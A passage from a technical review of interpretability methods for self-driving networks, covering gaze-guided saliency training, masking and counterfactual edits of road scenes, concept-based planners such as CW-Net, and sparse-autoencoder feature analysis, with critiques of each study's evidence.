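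A network trained with GABRIL's loss could closely match drivers' gaze without changing the cues it steers by. The loss trains a map that, like VisualBackProp's, leaves out the layers after the last convolution. The network could therefore keep strong activity at the lane line, which the later layers ignore, and steer by faint activity at a roadside banner, which they amplify. The gaze term does not penalise this. Training probably wouldn't produce exactly this arrangement, but a partial version is plausible whenever the shortcut helps to predict the driver's actions.

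Some losses use maps that take the later layers into account, but these maps can also miss what the model uses. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that saliency methods are too unreliable to be a good training signal. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, reward a vision-language model when its saliency falls inside a box that people drew around the relevant object. The share of saliency inside the box rose from 19% to 30%, and the model's answers improved. But the map follows only the influence that reaches the answer through the model's written reasoning, so a region outside the box could still affect the answer directly without reducing the reward. The team ran its deletion and insertion tests of the map on a model that had not yet been trained on the reward, and training a model to improve its map can make the map less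 faithful.

### Measuring what the training changed

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured the network's behaviour separately from its explanations. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted a shortcut to the right label, which was a coloured square, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. They then tested the trained networks on images that contained only the clothing and on images that contained only the shortcut:

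preference = accuracy with clothing only − accuracy with shortcut only

If a network scores 60% with only the clothing and 70% with only the shortcut, its preference for the clothing is −10 points. If gaze-style training increases the overlap between the network's explanation and the clothing but leaves the preference at −10, the training has changed the explanation without changing which cue the network relies on.

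Losses that pulled the explanation towards the clothing raised its overlap with the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. They raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer predicted the label, even though the team had tuned the strength of each loss on that same test. Training on images with the background removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but it helped less against the tint, which also covers the clothing. Masking a road image would have the same problem with a shortcut such as the colour of evening light.

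Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, trained networks with a loss that rewards Grad-CAM saliency inside the outline of the relevant object and penalises it outside. They ran deletion and insertion tests to compare these networks with others trained using rougher regions supplied by another model. When they deleted the highest-scoring pixels, confidence fell much faster in the networks trained with outlines, so those networks' maps were more faithful.

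That result concerns the maps more than the cues. The test removed the pixels that each network's own map ranked highest, which were mostly on the object for the outline-trained networks and often near the edge of the picture for the others. Removing the object will reduce the accuracy of any network that recognises objects more than removing the edge will. The two kinds of network were about equally accurate on intact pictures. For one design, tested on photographs of pets, the map's overlap with the object was 73% after training with outlines and 5% after training with the rougher regions, while accuracy was 90.6% and 91.5% respectively, so the networks with poor maps were probably using the animals too.

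A fair test would remove the same image regions for every network. Researchers could train one network normally, one with real gaze and one with shuffled gaze, then measure how much each network's steering changes when the lane edges are removed and when a suspected shortcut is removed. If the network trained on real gaze depends more on the lane edges and less on the shortcut than both of the others, the gaze has changed which cues it uses. For FocusDrive, researchers could replace the patch it picks with one from an empty stretch of road, keep the image unchanged and check whether the planned path changes.

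## Changing the image to see which cues control the driving

Researchers can test driving networks without relying on their saliency maps by removing the same part of the road from every network's input and measuring how far the steering moves. Early tests moved or blacked out highlighted regions, while recent ones erase a single car and paint in the road behind it. The newer tests isolate cues better, but they can still miss a cue that has a substitute elsewhere in the scene.

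### Shifting the highlighted regions

Bojarski and colleagues thought the objects in PilotNet's saliency maps clearly should influence steering. To test whether they did, the team selected every pixel that scored above a threshold and widened the resulting regions by 30 pixels, a distance chosen by trial. They widened the regions because each position in a deep layer draws on a large patch of the image. They then compared the steering when they shifted only these regions, only the rest of the image, or the whole image.

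Shifting the highlighted regions changed PilotNet's steering in proportion to the distance, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is better evidence than the maps alone, because it measures the output after the steering layers that VisualBackProp leaves out. Moving a cue is also more informative than erasing it, because it tests whether the network steers further when the cue moves further, as a network that follows a lane line should.

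However, the shifted regions may have been very large. PilotNet's 2016 design used input images 200 pixels wide and 66 high. If the team widened the regions at that scale, a single highlighted pixel would have become a patch about 61 pixels across, nearly a third of the image's width and almost its full height. Much of the road surface would then have moved with the lane lines. Shifting randomly chosen regions of the same total area would show how much of the effect came from size, but the paper doesn't report this control.

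The test also shifted lane markings, cars and grass together, so it can't separate their effects. Suppose shifting the whole image changes the steering value by 0.010 and shifting only the highlighted regions changes it by 0.009. The lane lines could account for all of the 0.009, or the parked cars could, or each could account for half. The result supports the claim that the maps highlight most of what affects PilotNet's steering, but not the claim that PilotNet steers by lane markings.

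### Masking attended regions one at a time

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested regions separately. Their network had the same kind of convolutional layers as PilotNet, followed by attention weights over a grid of 10 by 20 positions and a component that remembers earlier frames. They filtered its attention map as follows:

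1. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and blur it.
2. Sample 500 points from it, with more points where attention is higher.
3. Group points that lie close together in space and time into clusters, and ignore isolated points.
4. Draw an outline around each cluster and set every pixel inside it to zero.
5. Run the network again, and keep the cluster only if masking it affects the prediction.

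They used three datasets and compared networks with and without attention. Each error below is the average difference between the network's steering angle and the human driver's on test recordings.

| Dataset | Driving | Error without attention | Error with attention | Attended regions with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | About 7 hours, highway and urban, day and night | 2.54–2.58° | 2.44–2.56° | 62% |
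| HCE (a Hyundai research centre) | About 1 hour, highway, day | 1.27–1.57° | 1.18–1.25° | 58% |
| Udacity | About 8 hours, urban, day | 4.12–4.15° | 4.15–4.19° | Not reported |

Adding attention made little difference to accuracy, and most of the attended regions did not matter. Kim and Canny offer the sensible explanation that the attention stage has to pass on anything that might be important, such as a bush in a spot where road signs often stand, and later layers determine whether it affects the driving. They compare this to a person noticing something in peripheral vision before looking at it.

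They also conclude that the network relies on features people use while driving, such as lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead. The filter supports the claim that the remaining regions influence the network. The claim that those regions show features people use is based on looking at the maps, as it was for PilotNet.

The percentages depend on what counts as an effect, and the paper gives no threshold. Its description of the method also refers to a *decrease* in prediction performance, rather than any change in steering. Suppose a billboard draws a network off course, and masking the billboard brings the steering closer to the human driver's. The network was using the billboard, but a filter that keeps only cues whose removal worsens predictions would discard it. The explanation would then omit the kind of shortcut a developer needs to find.

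### When two cues can do the same job

Masking one region at a time has a deeper problem. Suppose a network estimates the curvature of its lane from the left line (l) and the right line (r). When both lines are visible, it steers by their average, ŷ = (l + r)/2. When only one is visible, it uses that one, and when neither is visible, it goes straight.

In a bend where both lines indicate 0.005, the output is 0.005. If a researcher masks either line alone, the network uses the other and the output stays at 0.005. The filter would therefore discard both lines as irrelevant, although the network steers by nothing else. The output falls to 0 only when both lines are masked together. Some of the 62% and 58% of regions that had no effect may have been redundant in this way.

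Researchers could mask combinations of regions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten regions make 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of any size. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, starts with every region masked, reveals the regions one by one, and averages each region's effect over all possible orders. In the example, whichever line appears first raises the output by 0.005, and the other adds nothing. Each line comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.0025.

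Shifting one line is often simpler. If the researcher moves the left line so that it indicates 0.007, the averaging network's output rises to 0.006, which shows that the network uses that line. A different network might steer by the left line and use the right one only as a backup. Its output would rise to 0.007 when the left line moved and would not change when the right line did. Masking either line would not affect either network's output, so the researcher could not use masking to tell the networks apart.

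This happens in real scenes too. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, erased objects one at a time from street scenes and describe cases where a person on a crosswalk and two red lights are all reasons for the car to stop. Removing any one leaves the other two, which are still reason enough. By contrast, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, show a scene where two slow vehicles block both lanes ahead. Removing either one opens a lane, so removing them one at a time can reveal the influence of both. Whether the test works therefore depends on how the objects combine as well as on the network.

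### Deletion curves and the problem of the gap

The deletion and insertion tests that Liu and colleagues used on vehicle detectors remove or restore many regions in the order a map ranks them. Each test's score is the area under a curve that plots how much of the original output is present at each step. A faithful map gives a small area for deletion, because the output drops early, and a large one for insertion.

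For example, suppose researchers remove a quarter of a road image at a time, and the network's steering falls to 40%, 20%, 10% and finally 0% of its original value. The area is

0.25 × (1/2 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0/2) = 0.30.

If regions were removed at random and the steering output fell evenly, the area under the curve would be 0.50. Because the removals accumulate, these curves are less affected by redundancy between cues. For example, if a map ranks both lane lines at the top, the output drops sharply once the second line is removed.

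But the network has to process an image with holes in it, which it probably never saw in training, so a change in its output may be a reaction to the holes themselves. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows how much this can matter for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. When the removed patches were filled with black, removing them in random order gave an area of 0.355. Six kinds of saliency map scored between 0.346 and 0.358, barely different from random order. When the team instead made the network leave the chosen patches out of its attention calculations, random order scored 0.512 and the two best maps scored 0.336.

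The choice of filling also changed which map ranked first. The test used one medical network with an accuracy of only 57%, so the figures won't carry over to driving, but the same problem could easily arise there. A black patch on a road can resemble a shadow or the back of a dark car, and a patch cut to the shape of a car still shows where the car was. Kim and Canny set masked pixels to zero, so some regions may have passed their filter because the network reacted to a black polygon.

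Only networks that process an image as separate patches and combine them through attention can leave patches out. PilotNet does not work this way, so researchers have to fill any region they remove with other pixels.

### Generated edits that change a decision

One answer is to generate a complete, realistic image in which only the cue has changed. Two methods from the research group Valeo.ai search for such an image automatically. The earlier one, by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, keeps the layout of the scene fixed and changes the appearance of things within it. Given a classifier M that decides whether a car can move forward or should stop, it minimises

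L(M(G(S, z)), y) + λ Σ ‖z_c − z_c⁰‖².

S assigns each pixel a category, such as car, road or building, and the network G turns this layout into an image. The code z_c describes the appearance of category c, and z_c⁰ is its original value. The first term is small when the classifier gives the opposite decision, y, and the second is small when the appearance has hardly changed. The result is a similar scene that gets a different decision. Users can also restrict the changes to one category.

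Changing the colour of traffic lights or brake lights often reversed the classifier's decision, as it would a human driver's. In one scene, changing only the traffic light switched the decision to moving forward, even though a stopped car blocked the way. Red or green gleams on building fronts could also reverse the decision. The supplement to *STEEX* also reports slight changes in road texture, which may indicate that the classifier relies on shortcuts.

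These examples show that a cue *can* change the decision, but they don't show that it usually controls it, because the search nearly always finds something (it succeeded more than 99.5% of the time). The search also cannot add a traffic light, since the layout is fixed, which may be why it put coloured light on a wall. Even so, a classifier that chooses "go" because a wall is green has a serious fault.

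*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction by representing a scene as 40 "blobs", each with a position, shape and appearance that the search can change. For a classifier that predicted whether a car could go left, moving a yellow car further left reversed the answer, and so did adding a double line to the road. Adding the line comes closer to testing a lane marking separately, which the PilotNet experiment did not do. Less reassuringly, in another scene, lighting the brake lights of a vehicle other than the one directly ahead switched the classifier's output from not stopping to stopping.

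The team also tested whether such images help people find a flaw. They trained a classifier to judge whether a car could turn right, but planted a flaw so that cars on the left also affected its answer. Twenty people saw its decisions on a set of images together with the edited versions, and another 20 saw only the decisions. When asked to describe what they had understood, 65% of the first group mentioned the left side, compared with none of the second. The first group also predicted the classifier's decisions on new images more accurately (70% against 52.5%).

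Both methods explain classifiers that choose among a few actions. A steering network has no boundary between actions for an edit to cross, so researchers would have to choose a target, such as a steering change of 0.002. Samadi, Shirian and colleagues also object in *SAFE* that generated edits often change features the user picked rather than those the model relies on. They propose using saliency maps to guide the edits, but if a map misses a cue, the search could miss it too.

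### Erasing road users

Studies from 2026 apply realistic edits to networks that plan a path. Panda and colleagues used an image generator to erase 3,062 objects, one at a time, from 210 street scenes. They gave the images to Alpamayo 1, an earlier version of NVIDIA's vision-language-action model, and measured the average distance between the paths it planned with and without each object:

AD = (1/T) Σ ‖p̄ₜ(without) − p̄ₜ(with)‖

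Here p̄ₜ is the model's planned position at time step t, averaged over several sampled paths, and T is the number of steps. Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Among the lights whose colour the team could identify, removing red ones moved the path much more than removing green ones (0.76 metres against 0.23).

These averages mostly fit what a driver would consider important, but the rankings within scenes often did not. A pedestrian who had already crossed sometimes ranked above one stepping into the car's path, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. The rankings also changed when the team repeated the test with different random seeds, with only about 40% of the objects in the top three staying there.

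Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model draws on the scene as a whole. That may be right, but a simpler possible explanation is that the model samples its paths at random. Two runs on the same unedited image would differ too, and the AD score doesn't subtract this difference. Panda and colleagues also note that 49.3% of removals brought the model's best path closer to the recorded one, about what chance would produce. The size of the edit may also matter, since larger objects tended to have larger effects. Repainting an equally large patch of empty road would help separate the effect of losing a bus from the effect of editing a large part of the image.

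The model also received a single still image from the front camera, with its other cameras blanked. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased objects from every camera view and frame in which they appeared. They first had five people rate three removal tools for realism and for traces left behind. The best tool scored 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. Its main advantage was that it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. The team still discarded edits that left signs of the object, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail-lights on the road.

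Blanking all the cameras gives a scale for judging smaller edits. On one dataset, it moved the planned path by an average of 2.6 to 3.3 metres, depending on the model, so an edit that moves the path by 0.3 metres has about a tenth of that effect.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) edited the front-camera image and kept the car's past motion and intended route the same. The test matters because past motion alone can predict recorded driving well, so a network could ignore the image. In one example, turning green lights red made the network plan a full stop instead of driving on. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. The team warns that imperfect edits may confound the results. A good control would use the same tool to recolour something irrelevant, such as a shop sign.

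Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a road map and a list of nearby objects instead of images, so they could delete an object without leaving editing artifacts. Reordering the list can change the plan even though it shouldn't, so they measured these changes and set thresholds that exceed 99% of them. They counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average.

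They then compared the relevant objects with the ones that received the most attention, in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. On single-lane straight roads, 98.3% of the relevant objects were among those with the most attention. At intersections, the figure was about 85% when one object was relevant and 48% when two were. Many irrelevant objects also received high attention. When a stricter cut-off left a single object, that object was relevant only 25–28% of the time on straight roads and about half the time at intersections.

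This agrees with Kim and Canny's finding nine years earlier that most attended regions had no effect, although the networks and tests are very different. The figures may make attention look somewhat worse than it is, because the limits are so high that an object that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second counts as irrelevant. Redundancy also affects the reference. If two pedestrians cross together, deleting either one may leave the plan unchanged, and attention to both would count as two mistakes.

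### Letting the changed scene play out

The four 2026 studies measure the effect of an edit on the path planned at one moment. That can make a cue look less important than it is. Suppose hiding a lane line changes a network's steering value by only 0.0002. On a straight road, a car that held this error for 100 metres would end up

0.0002 × 100² / 2 = 1 metre

off course, which at 20 metres per second takes five seconds. In a closed-loop test, the network would see the car drifting and might correct it using the other line, or it might continue out of the lane. A single planned path can't distinguish these outcomes. The reverse can also happen, when a large change in one frame disappears in the next and hardly moves the car.

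The CarRacing experiment by Razzaq and Zhao was a simple closed-loop intervention, since the networks had to drive after the game changed the background's colours. Researchers could make a more specific intervention in PilotNet's simulator by hiding the left line, the right line or both throughout a recorded drive and counting how often the simulator had to reset the car. They can also change the physical scene, for instance by removing a traffic cone during a road test. This avoids artificial images, but it is slow, and no two runs have exactly the same light and traffic.

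### The same test for people and networks

None of these experiments had people drive through the changed scenes, so they show which cues a network uses but not whether human drivers use them in the same way. The clearest test would be to change the scenes in the same way for people and networks. Land and Horwood's strips suit this well, because hiding the near part of the road affected people's steering differently from hiding the far part.

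People and networks would drive the same simulated bends in a closed loop at several speeds, seeing the whole road, only the near strip, only the far strip, or both strips. The researchers would measure how far the car wandered and how jerky the steering was. A network that uses the near and far road as people do should drift when it sees only the far strip, and steer jerkily at high speed when it sees only the near one. A network that relied entirely on the near lines would leave its lane when it saw only the far strip, but would drive just as well with only the near strip as with both.

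The strips would have to match in distance along the road, not in position in the image. A point 8.4 metres ahead is 7.5 degrees below the horizon for a driver whose eye is 1.1 metres above the road, but about 10 degrees below it for a camera mounted at 1.5 metres. In a small image like PilotNet's, a strip 1 degree high might be only a few rows of pixels, so both groups would probably need taller strips.

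The harder problem is that people can adapt to a strange display within minutes, while a trained network cannot. The network might fail because the image looks unfamiliar, even if it doesn't need the hidden part. Covering the rest of the road with plain asphalt instead of black would help, as would a control that hides an equally large area of sky or verge. Training the network on images with strips would make them familiar, but could also change which cues it uses.

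Shifting the two parts would avoid most of this. Researchers could move the near part of the road edges sideways by a small distance n, and the far part by f, and fit the change in steering as

Δŷ = a·n + b·f.

If moving the near part by 0.2 metres changes a network's steering value by 0.0010, and moving the far part by the same distance changes it by 0.0004, then a is 0.005 and b is 0.002. The network responds 2.5 times as strongly to the near part. The same calculation for people would give a ratio to compare with the network's, and repeating both measurements at different speeds would show whether people and the network depend more on the far part as they go faster. Every cue stays visible, so there are no gaps in the image to fill, and the test can still detect a cue's influence when another cue could replace it.

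It is unclear whether anyone has run either version on both people and a driving network. Psychologists have moved parts of a simulated road while people steered, and NVIDIA has separately shifted parts of the image while PilotNet steered.

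## Reading concepts and features inside the network

Shifting the lane edges in an image can show that a network steers by them, but reveals little about how the network represents them. A network that keeps clear of parked cars might have learned to recognise vehicles, or only dark strips at the roadside. To investigate, researchers can examine numbers inside the network instead of regions of the image. They look for a concept, a human-named property such as "close to cyclist" that is tied to a measurable quantity in the network. They then have to test whether that quantity affects the driving.

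### Information that is present but unused

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the scene from the activations in one layer. For the property "car ahead", a simple probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and σ converts the result to a probability. Researchers fit the weights w and the offset b to labelled scenes. If the probe is accurate on new scenes, the layer contains information about cars ahead.

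The network may still not use the information that a probe can read. Suppose a layer has one activation, h₁, that measures the curvature of the lane and another, h₂, that measures the brightness of the sky, and the later layers compute the steering as 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂. Probes could read both properties perfectly, but only the curvature affects the steering. To discover this, researchers have to change each activation and rerun the later layers. Raising h₁ by 0.001 changes the steering by 0.001, while raising h₂ doesn't change it.

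A probe can also pick up something that only correlates with the property. Drivers often brake behind another car, so a probe trained to detect cars ahead might instead be detecting the network's braking signal.

*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) studied single neurons in networks that follow a lane in a simulator. The simulator supplied the car's exact distance from the lane centre and its heading error. For each neuron, the team trained a decision tree to predict the activation from these two quantities, and each path through the tree gave a readable rule. One neuron distinguished more finely between situations where the car was right of the lane centre.

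The same two quantities determine the direction of the near point in Salvucci and Gray's model of human steering. If a car is d metres to the right of the lane centre and points μ radians too far to the right, a near point D metres ahead lies about μ + d/D radians to the left of its heading. A neuron that tracked this sum would match a human cue, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether changing the neuron changed the steering.

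### CW-Net: a planner that has to use named concepts

Another approach is to rebuild the planner so that it can act only on named concepts. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional did this with CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), which they published in Nature in September 2026. Kenny and colleagues used this module in the cyclist test.

The original planner ends in a reward layer, which scores possible paths so that the car can take the best one. CW-Net replaces this layer with a concept classifier, which turns the planner's activations into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and a new reward layer, which uses those scores to rate the paths. According to MIT News, the team used 130 million labelled examples to train CW-Net to recognise concepts, and designed it to mimic the original planner's decisions.

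As a simplified example, let c be the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" if the car keeps going. Suppose the new reward layer gives continuing a reward of 1 − 2c and stopping a reward of 0. If c is 0.9, continuing has a reward of −0.8, so the car stops. If c is 0.1, continuing has a reward of 0.8, so the car continues. The planner's other activations can affect this choice only by changing c. If a probe for stopped vehicles were instead attached to the side of the planner, those activations could affect the choice without changing the probe's score.

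Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, describes tests on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the paper's authors, notes that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel. In three situations, CW-Net's explanations contradicted the driver's own account of why the car had stopped:

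- The car stopped near a passenger drop-off zone, and the driver blamed the zone. The explanations pointed to parked vehicles nearby.
- The car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. When the researchers removed it, the car still stopped, and "approaching stopped vehicle" was active although no such vehicle was there.
- In the cyclist test, the driver credited the planner with stops that a rule-based backup system was making. Follow-up analysis confirmed what the explanations had indicated.

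The cone test combines an explanation with an intervention on the scene. Removing the cone ruled it out as the only cause, and the active concept, "approaching stopped vehicle", suggested where to look next. The concept did not identify the cue, because something else in the scene must have activated it. Tomov attributes the error to the planner's training data, which is plausible but leaves open whether the cue was a kerb, a shadow or the layout of the track.

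MIT News describes a planner that was not properly configured to detect cyclists. Tomov writes instead that the vehicle detected the cyclist properly but the planner did not base its decisions on the detection. If Tomov is right, a probe of the car's perception system could have found the cyclist and given false reassurance about the planner.

In their 2024 preprint, Kenny and colleagues also reported an online study with 120 participants. People who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed less with the wrong explanation of the car's behaviour than people who did not, with average ratings of 3.37 and 5.46. This shows that the explanations changed people's minds, though false but plausible ones might have done so too. The online studies in the published version, which used real situations from Las Vegas roads, provide better evidence. MIT News reports that participants in those studies became significantly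 better at predicting what the car would do. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) adds that researchers have yet to show that such insight comes early enough for people to intervene reliably.

### How far the claim of faithfulness goes

The team describes CW-Net's explanations as causally faithful. Tomov says that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. This can hold only for decisions that the learned planner makes, because in the cyclist test the backup system braked and the planner's concepts played no part.

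The design guarantees that the concept scores affect the planner's choice of path, but not that each score measures the concept it is named after. In the 2024 preprint, the concept classifier has a precision of 23% (the share of reported concepts that are present) and a recall of 77% (the share of present concepts that are reported). For every 100 times a concept with these figures is present, the classifier reports it 77 times and misses it 23 times. But it makes about 335 reports in total (77 / 0.23), so about 258 of them are false.

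Some of these errors may be harmless, since a false report matters little if it doesn't change the chosen path. Rare concepts also tend to have low precision even with a good classifier. Still, with these figures, a safety driver who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" can conclude only that the score with that name is high, not that the planner is responding to a stopped vehicle. The explanation can accurately describe the calculation and still mislead the driver about the cue.

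This also complicates the cone test. The original planner may have represented a stopped vehicle that was not there, as Tomov suggests, or the concept classifier may have produced one of its many false positives and CW-Net's new reward layer may have acted on it. Running the original planner past the same spot would show whether it stopped there too. Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving capability differs from that of leading algorithms by less than 1%, but planners with similar average scores can stop at different places for different reasons.

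Concept scores can also carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named for. If training CW-Net to imitate the planner also adjusts the concept classifier, a score of 0.31 instead of 0.30 for "close to cyclist" might indicate a bend in the road. Researchers could check for this by replacing the scores with correct human labels. If CW-Net then drove worse, its reward layer had probably been using something beyond the named concepts.

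### Finding features without a list

CW-Net can report only the concepts that its designers listed. If a planner relied on roadside banners and the list had no concept for them, CW-Net would either show their influence under a different concept or not show it at all. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for features without such a list.

They are needed because single activations often respond to several unrelated things. An autoencoder learns a set of directions, the columns of a matrix D, and describes each list of activations x as a combination of them, with strengths z. It minimises

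‖x − Dz‖²

while allowing only a few of the strengths to be above zero. Suppose a layer has two activations, and a lane line produces the pattern (1, 0), a parked car (0, 1) and a red light (0.7, 0.7). Each activation then responds to two of the three. If the layer's activations are (1.4, 1.4), the autoencoder can describe them as 2 units of red light, or as 1.4 units of lane line plus 1.4 of parked car. It prefers the first because it needs only one feature. That is usually a sensible choice, but it would be wrong if the scene contained a lane line and a parked car and no traffic light.

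Gagvani and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the planner they had tested with edited traffic lights and stop signs. Without using labels, they found four groups of features, which they could match to routes going straight, left or right with 98.3% accuracy. However, the planner receives the intended route as an input, so we should expect its activations to contain the route.

The team therefore tried different combinations of image, route and past motion to see which inputs the features depended on. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from route and past motion alone. The features are not just copies of route and past motion, but the image influences them less than one might expect in a camera-based planner.

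Gagvani and colleagues then compared two measurements for each feature. The first was how much the feature changed when they edited the image to turn a green light red, add a stop sign or add a pedestrian. The second was how much harder the planner braked when they increased the feature directly in ordinary scenes. Among features that help to stop the car, increasing one that rises when a light turns red should produce more braking, and increasing one that falls should produce less.

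The direction was as expected in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit accounted for about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. The team calls the alignment consistently positive but moderate in size, though even "moderate" seems generous. These features were among those that responded most to each edit, yet many evidently did not control braking in the expected direction.

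Changing one feature at a time may understate the features' influence. If several features represent a red light, raising one may do little, much as masking one lane line does little when the other is visible. The planner also picks from a fixed number of candidate paths, so changing a feature can change the paths' scores without changing which path the planner picks.

In another experiment, the team attached a small module that read the autoencoder's features and corrected the planner's scores for its candidate paths. The error of the selected paths fell by 3.44%, although the planner itself was unchanged. The activations must therefore have contained information about path quality that the planner's own scoring stage had not used. The sparse features were only partly responsible for the improvement, since a module that read the original activations achieved 80% of it.

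Researchers could connect the image edit to the feature more directly in a single test. They would shift the lane edges, hold a suspected lane-edge feature at its value from the unedited image, and run the rest of the network. If the shift normally changes the steering value by 0.0010 but changes it by only 0.0003 with the feature held, about 70% of the effect passes through that feature. This would show that the lane edges affect the feature and that the feature, in turn, affects the steering.

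### From features to driving scores

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, traced features through to the outputs of GTRS, a planner that rates many possible paths. GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each aspect of driving, such as progress, collisions and obeying traffic lights. The procedure has six steps:

1. Record the activations just before the heads, where each possible path has its own list of numbers.
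2. Train a sparse autoencoder on them.
3. Name features by looking at the scenes where they are most active and by tracing their contributions back to the camera image.
4. Estimate the effect of every feature on every head.
5. Measure the effects of the leading candidates exactly, and keep the strongest connections as a "circuit".
6. Switch off features that seem harmful, and score the paths that the planner then chooses.

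The second step changes how the network drives. The chosen autoencoder had 256 features, 64 of which could be active at once, and reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the activations. But when GTRS ran on the reproduced activations, its overall score on the NAVSIM benchmark fell from 0.524 to 0.496. The autoencoder therefore left out a small part of the activations that affects the planner's output, and no feature in the later analysis represents that part.

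In the third step, the features that were active in a scene often differed from those that contributed most to the chosen path. One feature corresponded to yellow road markings at left turns. In a scene where the car could turn left or go straight, this feature was highly active but counted against the straight path, which GTRS chose anyway. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that the image maps for individual features can mislead, because the design of GTRS tends to produce high values in the centre of the image, which can hide the part that relates to the feature.

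Motzkus and Bernhard also removed whole inputs to see which features changed. In another planner, iPad, removing the rear camera's image changed none of the features. Human drivers check their mirrors before changing lanes, so this is a clear difference in cue use, although Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the training data rarely required the planner to use the rear view.

The fourth step, attribution patching, estimates how much a head's score f would change if a feature returned to its average value:

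estimated effect = (∂f/∂z) × (z − z̄)

Here z is the feature's strength in the scene and z̄ is its average. The fifth step, activation patching, sets the feature to z̄, reruns the head and measures the actual change. The estimate, like a gradient map, gives zero for a feature whose effect has levelled off. Patching could miss such a feature because it tests only those that ranked highest in the estimate.

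The resulting circuit maps features in one layer to the heads. It shows which features influence which scores, but not how earlier layers computed those features from the image.

Motzkus and Bernhard examined a group of features that were active when there was a car ahead. These features affected every head. Their influence on the collision heads was greater for paths that would have hit the car, as one would want. But one of them, feature 58, also affected the traffic-light head. In the researchers' view, the planner had learned to associate a car close in front with obeying traffic lights, because such a car often means a junction or a red light.

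By that account, the car ahead is a shortcut for the traffic-light score. Human drivers use this association too, slowing down when the car in front does, but they also look for the light. The result doesn't rule out that GTRS also uses the light, because other features may represent it.

Activation patching shows that feature 58 influences the traffic-light score, but the name "car ahead" is less certain because it comes from the scenes where the feature is most active. If those scenes usually contain traffic lights as well as cars, the feature might represent a queue at a junction, including the lights. Erasing only the car, and separately only the light, would help to determine which it represents.

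In the final step, Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three features. One seemed to have a negative influence on several heads, and the other two were closely correlated with it.

| NAVSIM measure | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
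| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The overall score was higher than the original planner's, mostly because the car drove more cautiously. It made less progress, but it left the drivable area less often and caused fewer collisions. This is good evidence that the three features together affect driving. It provides little evidence about the traffic-light shortcut, because the traffic-light score was already almost perfect and feature 58 was not one of the three.

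The gain also needs a better comparison, because changing the autoencoder's size alone, with every feature left on, gave overall scores from 0.418 to 0.552, even among autoencoders that reproduced at least 98% of the variation. Repeatedly switching off three randomly chosen features would show how unusual a rise to 0.593 is.

### Editing features in driving world models

Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to driving world models, which both predict how a scene will develop and plan a path. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe each feature as a block of up to four directions, because a single direction may not capture everything about a car or a road. They compared where each block was active with the locations of labelled objects in 300 images.

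Tao and colleagues used an agreement score that is 1 when a block is active over exactly the right area. For their main method, the best-matching blocks averaged about 0.35 across four kinds of object, with 0.67 for roads and an average of about 0.24 for cars, large vehicles and traffic lights. Naming a block after one of these objects is therefore a rough approximation. They also state that their overall index of agreement describes semantic agreement rather than causal relevance.

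To test whether the blocks affect driving, the researchers altered them in two scenes where a model called SimWAM had planned a path that led to a collision. In the first, they strengthened one direction within a block that was active on the rears of cars, and SimWAM's car approached a truck more slowly and did not hit it. In the second, they removed the contribution of a block associated with roads, and the car slowed down, changed course and avoided another truck.

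The "road" block may signal that the lane ahead is clear. It was stronger when the lane was clearer (correlation 0.64), and removing a clear-lane signal would make the planner more cautious. This explains why removing the block avoided a crash better than its association with roads does. An intervention can therefore help to choose between two names for the same feature.

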